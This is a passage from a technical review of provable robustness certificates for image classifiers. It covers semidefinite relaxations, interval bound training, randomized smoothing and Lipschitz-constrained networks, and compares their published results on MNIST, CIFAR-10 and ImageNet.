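For networks with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues instead bounded the slope of the margin. If the slope is never steeper than some limit in the ball, the margin can't fall by more than that limit times the distance. The slope depends on which units are on, so they let each unit's own slope be any number from 0 to 1 and looked for the steepest combination. In the example, the margin is 1.5 at x = 0 and its slope is always between −1 and 1, which again gives a minimum of 0.5.

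With hundreds of units, finding the steepest combination is about as hard as MAXCUT, a classic problem in which one splits the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. No fast exact method is known, but semidefinite programming gives a good upper limit. It replaces each product of two unknowns with an entry in a matrix P and requires only that P have no negative eigenvalues, written P ⪰ 0. A rival class's lead over the correct class, anywhere in the ball, is then at most

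f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩, over all P ⪰ 0 with diagonal entries of at most 1

Here f(x) is the rival class's lead on the unaltered picture, M is a matrix built from the network's weights, and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in M and P. M doesn't depend on the picture, so one calculation for each pair of classes works for the whole test set. Duality helps too, because any trial solution of the dual gives a valid bound, and computing that bound mainly requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

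Later the same year, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, extended the approach to several layers with a new relaxation that handles units jointly. They illustrated it with two units, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −ε and ε. The two outputs sum to at most 2ε. IBP gives an upper bound of 4ε, and the triangle relaxation gives 3ε because it constrains each unit separately. The semidefinite relaxation gives about 2.41ε.

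The extra precision was slow to compute. Certifying one picture took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, versus about 5 for the linear program. The certificate was not always exact, either. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) proved that, for a restricted form of the attack problem, it is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions but usually too pessimistic for several layers (see "Whether loose bounds are a temporary obstacle").

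### Proofs that fit only their own networks

Raghunathan and colleagues ran all three certificates on three MNIST networks at radius 0.1. One network was trained against the slope bound, one against Wong and Kolter's bound, and one against attacks alone. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each certificate failed to prove robust, along with each network's error under attack.

| | Trained on the slope bound | Trained on Wong and Kolter's bound | Adversarially trained |
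|---|---|---|---|
| Error under attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Unproved by the slope bound | 35% | 93% | not applicable |
| Unproved by the triangle relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Unproved by the later semidefinite relaxation | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The slope bound and the triangle relaxation each prove almost nothing about networks other than the one trained for them. On a typical picture, about 20% of the hidden units could switch in the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, compared with 75% in the one trained on the slope bound. The triangles therefore fit the first network closely and the second poorly.

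These figures support certified training because they show that a proof method that takes little computation can fail on a network that withstands attacks fairly well and succeed on another of the same size. But a developer who wants to use such a method has to choose it before training. The later semidefinite relaxation worked on all three networks, but they were small, with at most 500 hidden units.

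### The results of 2018

The strongest attack Wong and Kolter tried on their MNIST network raised its error to 4.11%, not far below the proved limit of 5.8%. The same attack raised the error of an ordinarily trained network to 81.68%.

In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (May 2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues also used the fact that any dual solution gives a valid bound. They trained a second network to propose dual solutions for the first. A poor proposal could weaken the bound but not invalidate it. Their method matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result after 6 minutes of training, compared with 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics processor, and produced what they believed was the first non-trivial bound for CIFAR-10.

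In a comparison that turned out to be important, Dvijotham and colleagues tested the simplest option, in which the second network always proposes zeros and the dual bound reduces to plain interval bounds. They expected it to do worst. It did, but on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.03 it left 72.21% of images unproved or misclassified, not far above the 70.79% for their best design.

That autumn Gowal and colleagues dropped the second network and tuned interval training by itself. The table shows verified error (100% minus certified accuracy). The "earlier result" column gives the best published figure that Gowal and colleagues cited at each radius.

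| Test set and radius | Earlier result, verified error | IBP training, verified error | IBP training, error on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% | 1.06% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% | 1.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.11% | 49.98% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% | 50.51% |
| ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64, 1/255 | none | 93.87% | 84.04% |

IBP training did worse only at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius. Its improvement at 8/255 is smaller than it looks, because Dvijotham and colleagues had already reached 73.33% at a radius of 0.03, just under 8/255.

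The ImageNet figure means that the network classified 6.13% of pictures correctly with a proof of robustness. Guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right, so the bound was informative, though still far from useful. Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this kind on ImageNet. The same design misclassified 48.84% of unaltered pictures after ordinary training and 84.04% after IBP training. After adversarial training, it classified about 30% correctly under attack, but without a proof.

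### Why the success of the loosest method encouraged hope

Researchers had assumed that better guarantees would need tighter bounds. Wong and Kolter had dismissed intervals after measuring them on an untrained network. Their measurement was accurate, but it did not show how intervals would perform on a network trained against them. Gowal and colleagues tested this by comparing the interval bound propagation (IBP) bound with the result of an exact solver, which had ten minutes per image and fell back on a linear program if it ran out of time. On their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the verified error was 68.44% with IBP alone and 67.96% with the solver. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. IBP thus verified nearly as many images as the solver, using only as much computation as two runs of the network. The gap was larger at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, where the solver lowered the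 verified error from 55.88% to 49.98%.

Speed was a second reason for hope. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even with random projections to speed it up. The ImageNet network had 1.8 million hidden units, several times more than any earlier network with a non-trivial guarantee. If loose bounds no longer mattered much after training, the computation needed for a proof no longer seemed to be the obstacle to certifying large models.

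There also seemed to be room for improvement. Gowal and colleagues suggested using tighter but slower relaxations early in training, when interval bounds are loosest, and switching to IBP later. Nobody had a settled explanation of why training with such a crude bound worked so well, so a better understanding might bring further gains. Li and colleagues later reported a conjecture that the IBP bound is easier to reduce in training because it changes more smoothly than tighter bounds as the weights change.

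The argument's main weakness is that a tight bound shows only that a network is easy to verify. Training can tighten the bound by giving up abilities that are hard to verify, and there were signs that it did. Many of the trained networks' feature-detecting filters were mostly zeros, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that IBP "strongly limits the capacity of the underlying network". They recommended larger networks to compensate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassified half of the unaltered images, compared with about a sixth for an ordinary network. The exact solver found hardly any more proofs, so a better verifier could not have helped much, and any large improvement required training a different network.

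The case therefore depends on whether there are accurate networks with proofs that take little compute, and whether training can find them. By the end of 2018, the answer was close to yes for MNIST at 0.1. For natural photographs, it was a hope. Raghunathan and colleagues had written that, given expressive enough certification methods and networks, and strong enough specifications, researchers might end up "finally closing the chapter on adversarial vulnerabilities in the visual domain". The section "Whether certified training kept improving" covers the attempts to achieve this.

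## The case for averaging over random noise

Interval bounds and convex relaxations track a set of inputs through a network layer by layer, so the proof gets harder as the network grows. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers argued for an approach that doesn't examine the network's internals. They proved results about the answer a network gives most often on noisy copies of a picture, which requires only the network's outputs. Cohen and colleagues, who named the method randomized smoothing, suspected that no sophisticated analysis of a large network's decision boundaries was computationally feasible. Their theorem assumes nothing about the network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) agree in *Position*, an otherwise critical paper, that smoothing suits almost any design, because it changes only what happens before the first layer and after the last.

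Smoothing also turns robustness into a more familiar problem. To get large certified radii, a developer needs a classifier that is accurate on noisy images, and researchers are already good at training accurate classifiers.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first proof of this kind. Differential privacy is a standard for computing statistics from a database without exposing the people in it. A program A meets the standard by adding noise, so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. For any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of results,

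P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + τ

where λ and τ are small numbers that set the strength of the protection.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated a picture as the database and its colour values as the records. Two pictures count as neighbours if the attacker could turn one into the other. If a classifier adds enough noise to meet the standard, its average score for each class obeys the same inequality. An attacker can therefore lower the leading class's average score only so far, and raise a rival's only so far. The leader is sure to stay ahead if

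leader's average > e^(2λ) · best rival's average + (1 + e^λ) · τ

The black-box property holds because, in differential privacy, any further calculation on a private result is still private. Noise added near the input therefore protects every later step, however complicated. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network in front of Inception, a large image classifier from Google, and briefly retrained Inception to work with it. This gave them the first certified defence for ImageNet.

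### The vote and the radius

Cohen and colleagues kept the noise but dropped the privacy analysis. Call the original network the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f is most likely to give when every colour value of x receives independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of standard deviation σ. Let pA be a lower limit on the probability of the leading class, and pB an upper limit on the probability of every other class. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

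R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. For the same numbers, the privacy condition gives a radius of only about 0.2, even with the best choice of λ and τ.

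Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note which class comes first.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class. The copies have to be new, because the luck that put a class first in the small sample would also inflate its share.
3. From the count, compute a lower limit pA that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
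4. Set pB to 1 − pA, since the other classes can't share more than what is left. The formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If pA is not above one half, abstain.

The shortcut in step 4 gives a smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 20%, the full formula gives a positive radius, while the shortcut gives none. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) recommends extra caution with the full formula, because it needs confidence limits on several quantities that depend on one another.

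The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture a Euclidean distance of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the large random changes as drowning out the small hostile ones.

### Why the formula holds

Suppose an attacker moves a picture of a cat from x to x′, a distance d away. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of x′ form an overlapping cloud of the same shape around x′. The defender knows only that the base classifier labels at least 90% of the first cloud "cat". The defender must therefore allow for the worst classifier that fits this fact, the one that labels as little of the second cloud "cat" as possible.

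The worst classifier assigns "dog" first to the places where copies of x′ are most common relative to copies of x, and continues until "dog" covers 10% of the cloud around x. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two probability distributions apart, shows that no other arrangement is worse for the defender. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of one to the other depends only on how far a point lies along the direction from x to x′. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with "cat" on the side containing x and "dog" on the other.

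The boundary has 90% of the first cloud on its near side, so it lies 1.28 standard deviations from x, a distance of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. After the attacker's move, the share of "cat" votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

where Φ turns a position back into a probability. A move of 0.3 leaves "cat" with 75% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 leaves it with exactly half. Since "cat" keeps its majority over any shorter distance with the worst classifier, it keeps it with the real one.

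Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave a shorter proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They showed that applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share gives a value that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example, this value starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so the input must move at least 0.64 before the value reaches zero, where the vote is tied.

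Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger one. For any alteration larger than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at the altered input. Getting a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network or a network that is more accurate under noise.

Although R is tight in this sense, a particular smoothed classifier may be robust over a much larger radius. The formula treats the network as a black box, so R has to hold for every classifier with the same votes. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier that takes a single number and answers −1 in a band around zero and 1 everywhere else, with the band just narrow enough for 1 to win the vote at zero. Moving away from zero in either direction only increases the votes for 1, so the smoothed classifier's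 answer never changes, but the certified radius can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### How the sample limits the radius

The certified radius R grows without limit as pA approaches 1, but a finite sample can't show that pA is 1. If all n copies get the same answer, the best lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of that is about 3.8, so no picture can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ at this sample size.

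| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Ten times the computation adds little more than half a σ. Better statistics help when someone only wants to know whether a picture passes at a given radius, because sampling can stop once the answer is clear. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a stopping rule that needed 531 copies on average at radius 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. (For the running cost on large pictures, see "How much has been guaranteed on full-size images".)

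### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network inside it, which may be as easy to fool as before. A user who wants the protection has to replace the network's single answer with a vote among its answers on noisy copies of each input.

The smoothed classifier cannot be computed exactly, because its answer is the majority over all possible noisy copies. A working system might instead classify 100 or 1,000 copies, returning the leading class if it is clearly ahead and abstaining otherwise. Cohen and colleagues set the threshold so that the system has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the smoothed classifier's. They could not have guaranteed this without abstention, because no fixed number of copies can reliably settle a nearly tied vote. In their accuracy figures, an abstention counts as a failure.

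This risk adds to the 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong, so a user who relies on both faces a combined risk of up to 0.2%. Across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten.

An attacker can still try to make the system abstain. In the cat example, an alteration of size 0.6, which is inside the certified radius, could reduce the "cat" vote to 53%. The ideal answer would still be "cat", but a system with 100 copies would usually abstain. The certificate rules out a wrong answer within the radius, subject to the small error probability, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. Cohen and colleagues note that one could instead certify a smaller radius within which the leading answer stays ahead by a chosen margin.

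Rounding can break these certificates too. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built an example in which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example existed at a distance of 0.8. They used the same technique to produce false certificates on CIFAR-10. They also gave a corrected procedure for inputs with a fixed set of values, such as ordinary image files. It runs almost as fast, and its certificates for the image classifiers they tested were very similar to the usual ones, so the flaw probably hasn't distorted published results much.

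### Training for the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is accurate under heavy noise, and ordinary networks aren't. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and found that it classified 9% of unaltered pictures correctly, about as good as guessing. To avoid this problem, Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, regard the need for retraining as a serious limit on the black-box argument, because the proof usually gives no useful guarantee without it.

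Training on noise restricts a network less than training against computed bounds. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a later, scaled-up version of Wong and Kolter's method, using the same small network for both. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii, and a larger base network widened its lead. They attributed the result to the capacity that networks lose when trained against computed bounds. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because its certificates hold only with high probability, while Wong and Kolter's hold with certainty.

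Salman, Yang and colleagues improved the base classifier with adversarial training, but first they needed an attack that worked on the vote. Cohen and colleagues had suggested looking for the alteration that most increases the network's average loss over noisy copies, and had found such attacks ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead averaged the network's probabilities first and computed the loss from the average:

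- average loss: the mean of −log(probability of the correct class) over the noisy copies
- loss of the average: −log(mean probability of the correct class over the noisy copies)

Suppose one alteration gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another, and a second alteration gives it 0.4 on both. The first has the higher average loss, 2.3 against 0.9, because its loss on one copy is very large. But the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier, since it lowers the mean probability to 0.4 instead of 0.5.

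"Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers" applied adversarial training to the averaged classifier. Each training step used one to eight noisy copies of an input to estimate the average's loss, searched for the alteration to the input that raised this loss most, and trained the network on noisy versions of the altered input. Like any attack, this search may miss the worst case, but the certificate is still valid because it is computed afterwards from the vote and doesn't depend on how the network was trained. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier did noticeably worse because it doesn't prepare the network for noise.

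### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing places a denoiser, a network that removes noise from pictures, in front of an unchanged classifier and smooths the two together as the base classifier. Attackers had broken earlier defences that used denoisers to remove the attacker's alteration, but here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added. A poor denoiser lowers the winning class's share of the vote and shrinks the certified radius, but it can't make the certificate false.

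Salman and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10 by training a denoiser so that the classifier gave each denoised picture the same label as the original, rather than training it only to restore the original colour values. This method requires access to the classifier's gradients, which customers of a commercial service don't have, so the researchers also trained denoisers on stand-in classifiers. With these denoisers, they certified answers from the image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai without seeing the models.

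Diffusion models provided a much better denoiser that nobody had to train for the purpose. These are image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures. During training, a diffusion model sees pictures of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

where α falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise takes over. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, matched this to smoothing by choosing the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ². On the diffusion model's own colour scale, σ = 0.5 gives α = 0.8. They added the noise, multiplied the picture by √α, ran the diffusion model once, classified the result and repeated the process for the vote.

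The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The clean accuracy is that of the model used at radius 0.5.

| Base classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Certified accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Network trained on noisy pictures | 75% | 43% | 22% |
| Network trained against attacks on the vote | 75.6% | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Ordinary network behind a custom denoiser | 62% | 41% | 19% |
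| Ordinary network behind a diffusion model | 88.1% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| The same, with the classifier adjusted to denoised pictures | 91.2% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Part of the improvement comes from the classifier, which had 87 million parameters and was trained on a much larger set of images. With a smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% at radius 0.5. After brief fine-tuning on denoised images, the smaller classifier reached 63.8%, so the method doesn't depend on the extra data.

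Diffusion models helped least at large radii. At a radius of 1.0, the best specially trained networks certified almost 40% of images. Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the denoiser, which adds false details when the noise is heavy and may turn the picture into one of another class. Removing the noise over many steps, as image generators normally do, made the problem worse because each step adds fresh noise and more false details. Removing it in a single step gave a blurry but mostly faithful picture.

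Work on repeated denoising brought differential privacy back. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a newer form of it that gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' radius and also covers defences that examine a picture several times, with each step depending on what the earlier ones found. Steps with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as a single step with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

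Using two noisy copies of a picture at noise level 0.71, for example, gives the same guarantee as using one at noise level 0.5. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies this principle to a diffusion model that starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses noisy copies of the picture to reconstruct it.

### One noise level for every picture

No single choice of σ works well at every radius. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' unadjusted classifier certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 samples is 3.8σ, or 0.95. Doubling σ raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 32.1%, but lowered it at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 53.4% and reduced clean accuracy from 88.1% to 77.0%.

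Choosing σ separately for each picture is an obvious remedy, but the proof compares two clouds of the same width, so it no longer applies if the attacker's alteration also changes σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ may vary as long as it is constant within the certified ball. They used one smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list and a second to classify the picture with that σ. Each gets a certificate with half of the permitted failure probability, and the smaller of the two radii applies to the final answer. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, this raised certified accuracy by 15% to 20% in relative terms over earlier methods that vary the noise. Classifying a picture took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

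## The case for networks with limited sensitivity

Randomized smoothing works because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change as the input moves. Other researchers build a similar limit into the network itself, so it needs neither noise nor a vote. Mangal and colleagues, including Klas Leino, Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, argued in 2023 that this was the most promising route to models that are accurate, robust and quick to certify. They thought certification was useful mainly when the developer trains the network for it. They noted that for networks trained in other ways, even small ones, the best verifiers could take five minutes per picture to settle 80% of cases.

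### From sensitivity to a radius

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can move per unit of movement in its input. Write f(x) for the list of class scores that a network gives to the picture x. A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that, for any two pictures,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

with both distances Euclidean. The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but a bound is easy. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any input, and a ReLU's constant is 1. Each layer passes on at most its own constant times the change it receives, so the product of the layers' constants is a bound for the whole network.

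An attacker who moves the picture a distance d can move the list of scores by at most L·d. That movement does most damage if it lowers the top score and raises the runner-up by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2·L·d. The answer therefore cannot change within a distance of

R = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

Suppose a network has three layers with constants 2, 1.5 and 1, and scores a picture 4.1 for "cat" and 2.9 for "dog". Then L = 3, the gap is 1.2, and R = 1.2 / (1.41 × 3), or about 0.28.

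The developer computes L once, after training, and running the network gives the scores. A certificate therefore involves no sampling error and takes about one forward pass, compared with 100,000 for Cohen and colleagues' smoothing procedure. That is fast enough to check every picture as it arrives.

A wide gap guarantees little if L is large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but an alteration of size 0.07 closed it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

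### Keeping the layers within bounds

The product of the layers' constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged and the true constant is 1. Orthogonal weights avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect an input without changing its length, so any number of such layers has a constant of exactly 1. Developers have three main ways to get them:

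- Add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when the weight table W is orthogonal. This pulls the weights towards orthogonality, but they may never quite reach it.
- Let training adjust an unrestricted table θ, and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights. This W is orthogonal for every θ, but training has to work through the formula at every step.
- Start with an orthogonal W and have each training step multiply it by a small rotation, so that it stays orthogonal.

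The nonlinear layers can waste sensitivity too. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the layer that produces x and −x has a Lipschitz constant of √2, and so does the layer that adds the results. Multiplying these gives a bound of 2, although the true constant is 1, which halves every certified radius. The MaxMin activation avoids this by sorting its inputs in pairs, larger first. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, it returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2 gives |x|. Each step has a constant of 1, so the bound is also 1.

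Training must also widen the gaps between scores, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny changes to the input. The GloRo method adds an artificial class to the network's output. Its score is the highest that any other class could reach within the ball, relative to the leading class. If the artificial class has the highest score, the picture has no certificate. Ordinary training penalizes this as a wrong answer, so it also trains the network to be certifiable.

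GloRo estimates each layer's constant with a procedure that approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which GloRo's reference code certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on too many pictures for that figure to be correct. Other procedures avoid this problem by approaching the constant from above.

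### The linear residual block

Most deep image classifiers use residual blocks, which add a small network's output g(x) to its input x. This makes deep networks easier to train, but it also makes their sensitivity hard to bound tightly. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if g stretches some change in the input by K without changing its direction. If g(x) = −0.5x, for example, the block returns 0.5x and has a constant of 0.5, but the bound is 1.5. The usual bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its blocks, so the excess grows with each block.

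Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, removed the nonlinear part from g. Each block in their design, LiResNet, computes x + Conv(x), where Conv is a single convolution, a linear layer that applies the same small filter all over the picture. Because the whole block is linear, they could merge it into one equivalent convolution and estimate its constant directly. A MaxMin layer after the block provides the nonlinearity.

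LiResNet's certified accuracy rose with depth on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, whereas earlier designs gained nothing from extra layers. As far as Hu and colleagues knew, LiResNet also produced the first non-probabilistic certificates on full-size ImageNet images (see "How much has been guaranteed on full-size images").

They also changed the training loss. GloRo pushes away only the closest rival class, and when there are many classes, the closest rival keeps changing. In the first 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, more than 30% of pictures had a different closest rival from one pass to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. The new loss pushes away all the rivals at once.

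Transformers, the design behind modern language models, are harder to certify. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the layers' sensitivity has no upper limit. Researchers have built substitute layers with limited sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

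Mangal and colleagues argued that certified networks need not, in theory, lose clean accuracy, though many researchers regard this loss as a fundamental trade-off. Suppose that any two pictures with different true classes are more than 2ε apart, as measurements on standard test sets suggest at the usual radii. Balls of radius ε around pictures of different classes then never overlap, so a classifier can assign each ball the class of the picture at its center and be both accurate and robust.

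This classifier can also be easy to certify. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) proved that for any decision boundary a network with a Lipschitz bound can produce, there is a function with the same boundary whose score gap at each point is proportional to the point's distance from the boundary. Dividing the gap by the function's Lipschitz constant then gives the exact radius at every point.

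A well-known proof that accuracy and robustness conflict assumes that the classes overlap. Mangal and colleagues replied that two identical pictures could then have different correct labels, so asking for robustness would make little sense. This is a good answer to the claim that a conflict is mathematically unavoidable, but it doesn't show that training can find the ideal function. A program that gives each picture the label of the nearest training picture is accurate and robust on well-separated training data, yet may do badly on new pictures. Mangal and colleagues conceded that the ideal function might not be easy, or even practical, to learn.

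Leino identified one of the difficulties. ReLU and MaxMin networks are piecewise linear, so their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at edges. Suppose the decision boundary has a right-angled corner, the score gap is the larger of x₁ and x₂, and we want a radius of 1. The point (0.8, 0.8) is robust at that radius because the nearest part of the boundary, the corner, is 1.13 away. But its score gap is only 0.8 and the gap has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the point cannot be certified at radius 1. Certifying it would require contours that curve around the corner, which the network can only approximate with many flat pieces.

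Two hidden units were enough to draw the best boundary for Leino's two-dimensional test data, but a network with 20 could not certify all the points, and it took 200 to certify nearly all of them. The problem is worse at corners in higher dimensions. By Leino's formula, if the contours run parallel to a ten-dimensional corner, more than 99% of the points in the small cube facing it are robust but uncertifiable. Real networks may have few such corners near real pictures, so the hundredfold increase in units may not carry over. Leino also warned that training adds the extra pieces only where training pictures need them, which may leave new pictures uncertified, and suggested smooth activations as a remedy.

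### SortNet and the maximum norm

Under the maximum norm, ordinary Lipschitz layers have a more basic limitation. A linear unit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 only if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1. Suppose a unit has to detect whether any of 784 pixels is on. If it weights them equally, each weight is at most 1/784, so switching on one pixel barely changes the output. Taking the maximum of the pixels also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it detects a single lit pixel perfectly.

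In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that networks built from ordinary Lipschitz layers cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on some sets of pictures with d black-or-white pixels. This holds however large the networks are, however well they are trained, and whatever activation they apply to each unit. For 784 pixels the limit is about 0.0006, although a function exists that certifies a radius of 0.5.

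Each unit in SortNet adds a learned offset to each input, takes the absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up with shrinking weights, such as 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so training instead drops each value at random, with a probability of one half for these weights, and takes the largest of those left. On average, this gives the same result as the weighted sum.

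The design made a large difference on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where SortNet certified 93.40% of test images and an earlier MaxMin network certified 2%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet certified 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Four years later, the best ReLU network that Melis and colleagues found still certified only 35.84% at that radius.

At smaller radii, SortNet certifies fewer pictures than the best ReLU networks. It certified 56.94% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255, compared with 65.08% for the best ReLU network in the 2026 comparison, and 18.18% of Tiny ImageNet pictures at 1/255, compared with 28.19%. In 2022 it led on CIFAR-10 at both 2/255 and 8/255 among methods that could certify the test set in a reasonable time. ReLU training has since improved enough to overtake it at 2/255 but not at 8/255.

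### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Most work on Lipschitz networks uses the Euclidean norm, with radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet, which uses a new formula for orthogonal weights and a loss that stops widening a picture's score gap once it is large enough. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters. They rotated the weights directly during training and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the picture. They had proved that a shift, with or without a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances.

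The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with a 2021 network for comparison. "Generated" means that training also used pictures from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | CIFAR-10 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
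| LipNeXt | 64 million | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | plus generated | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
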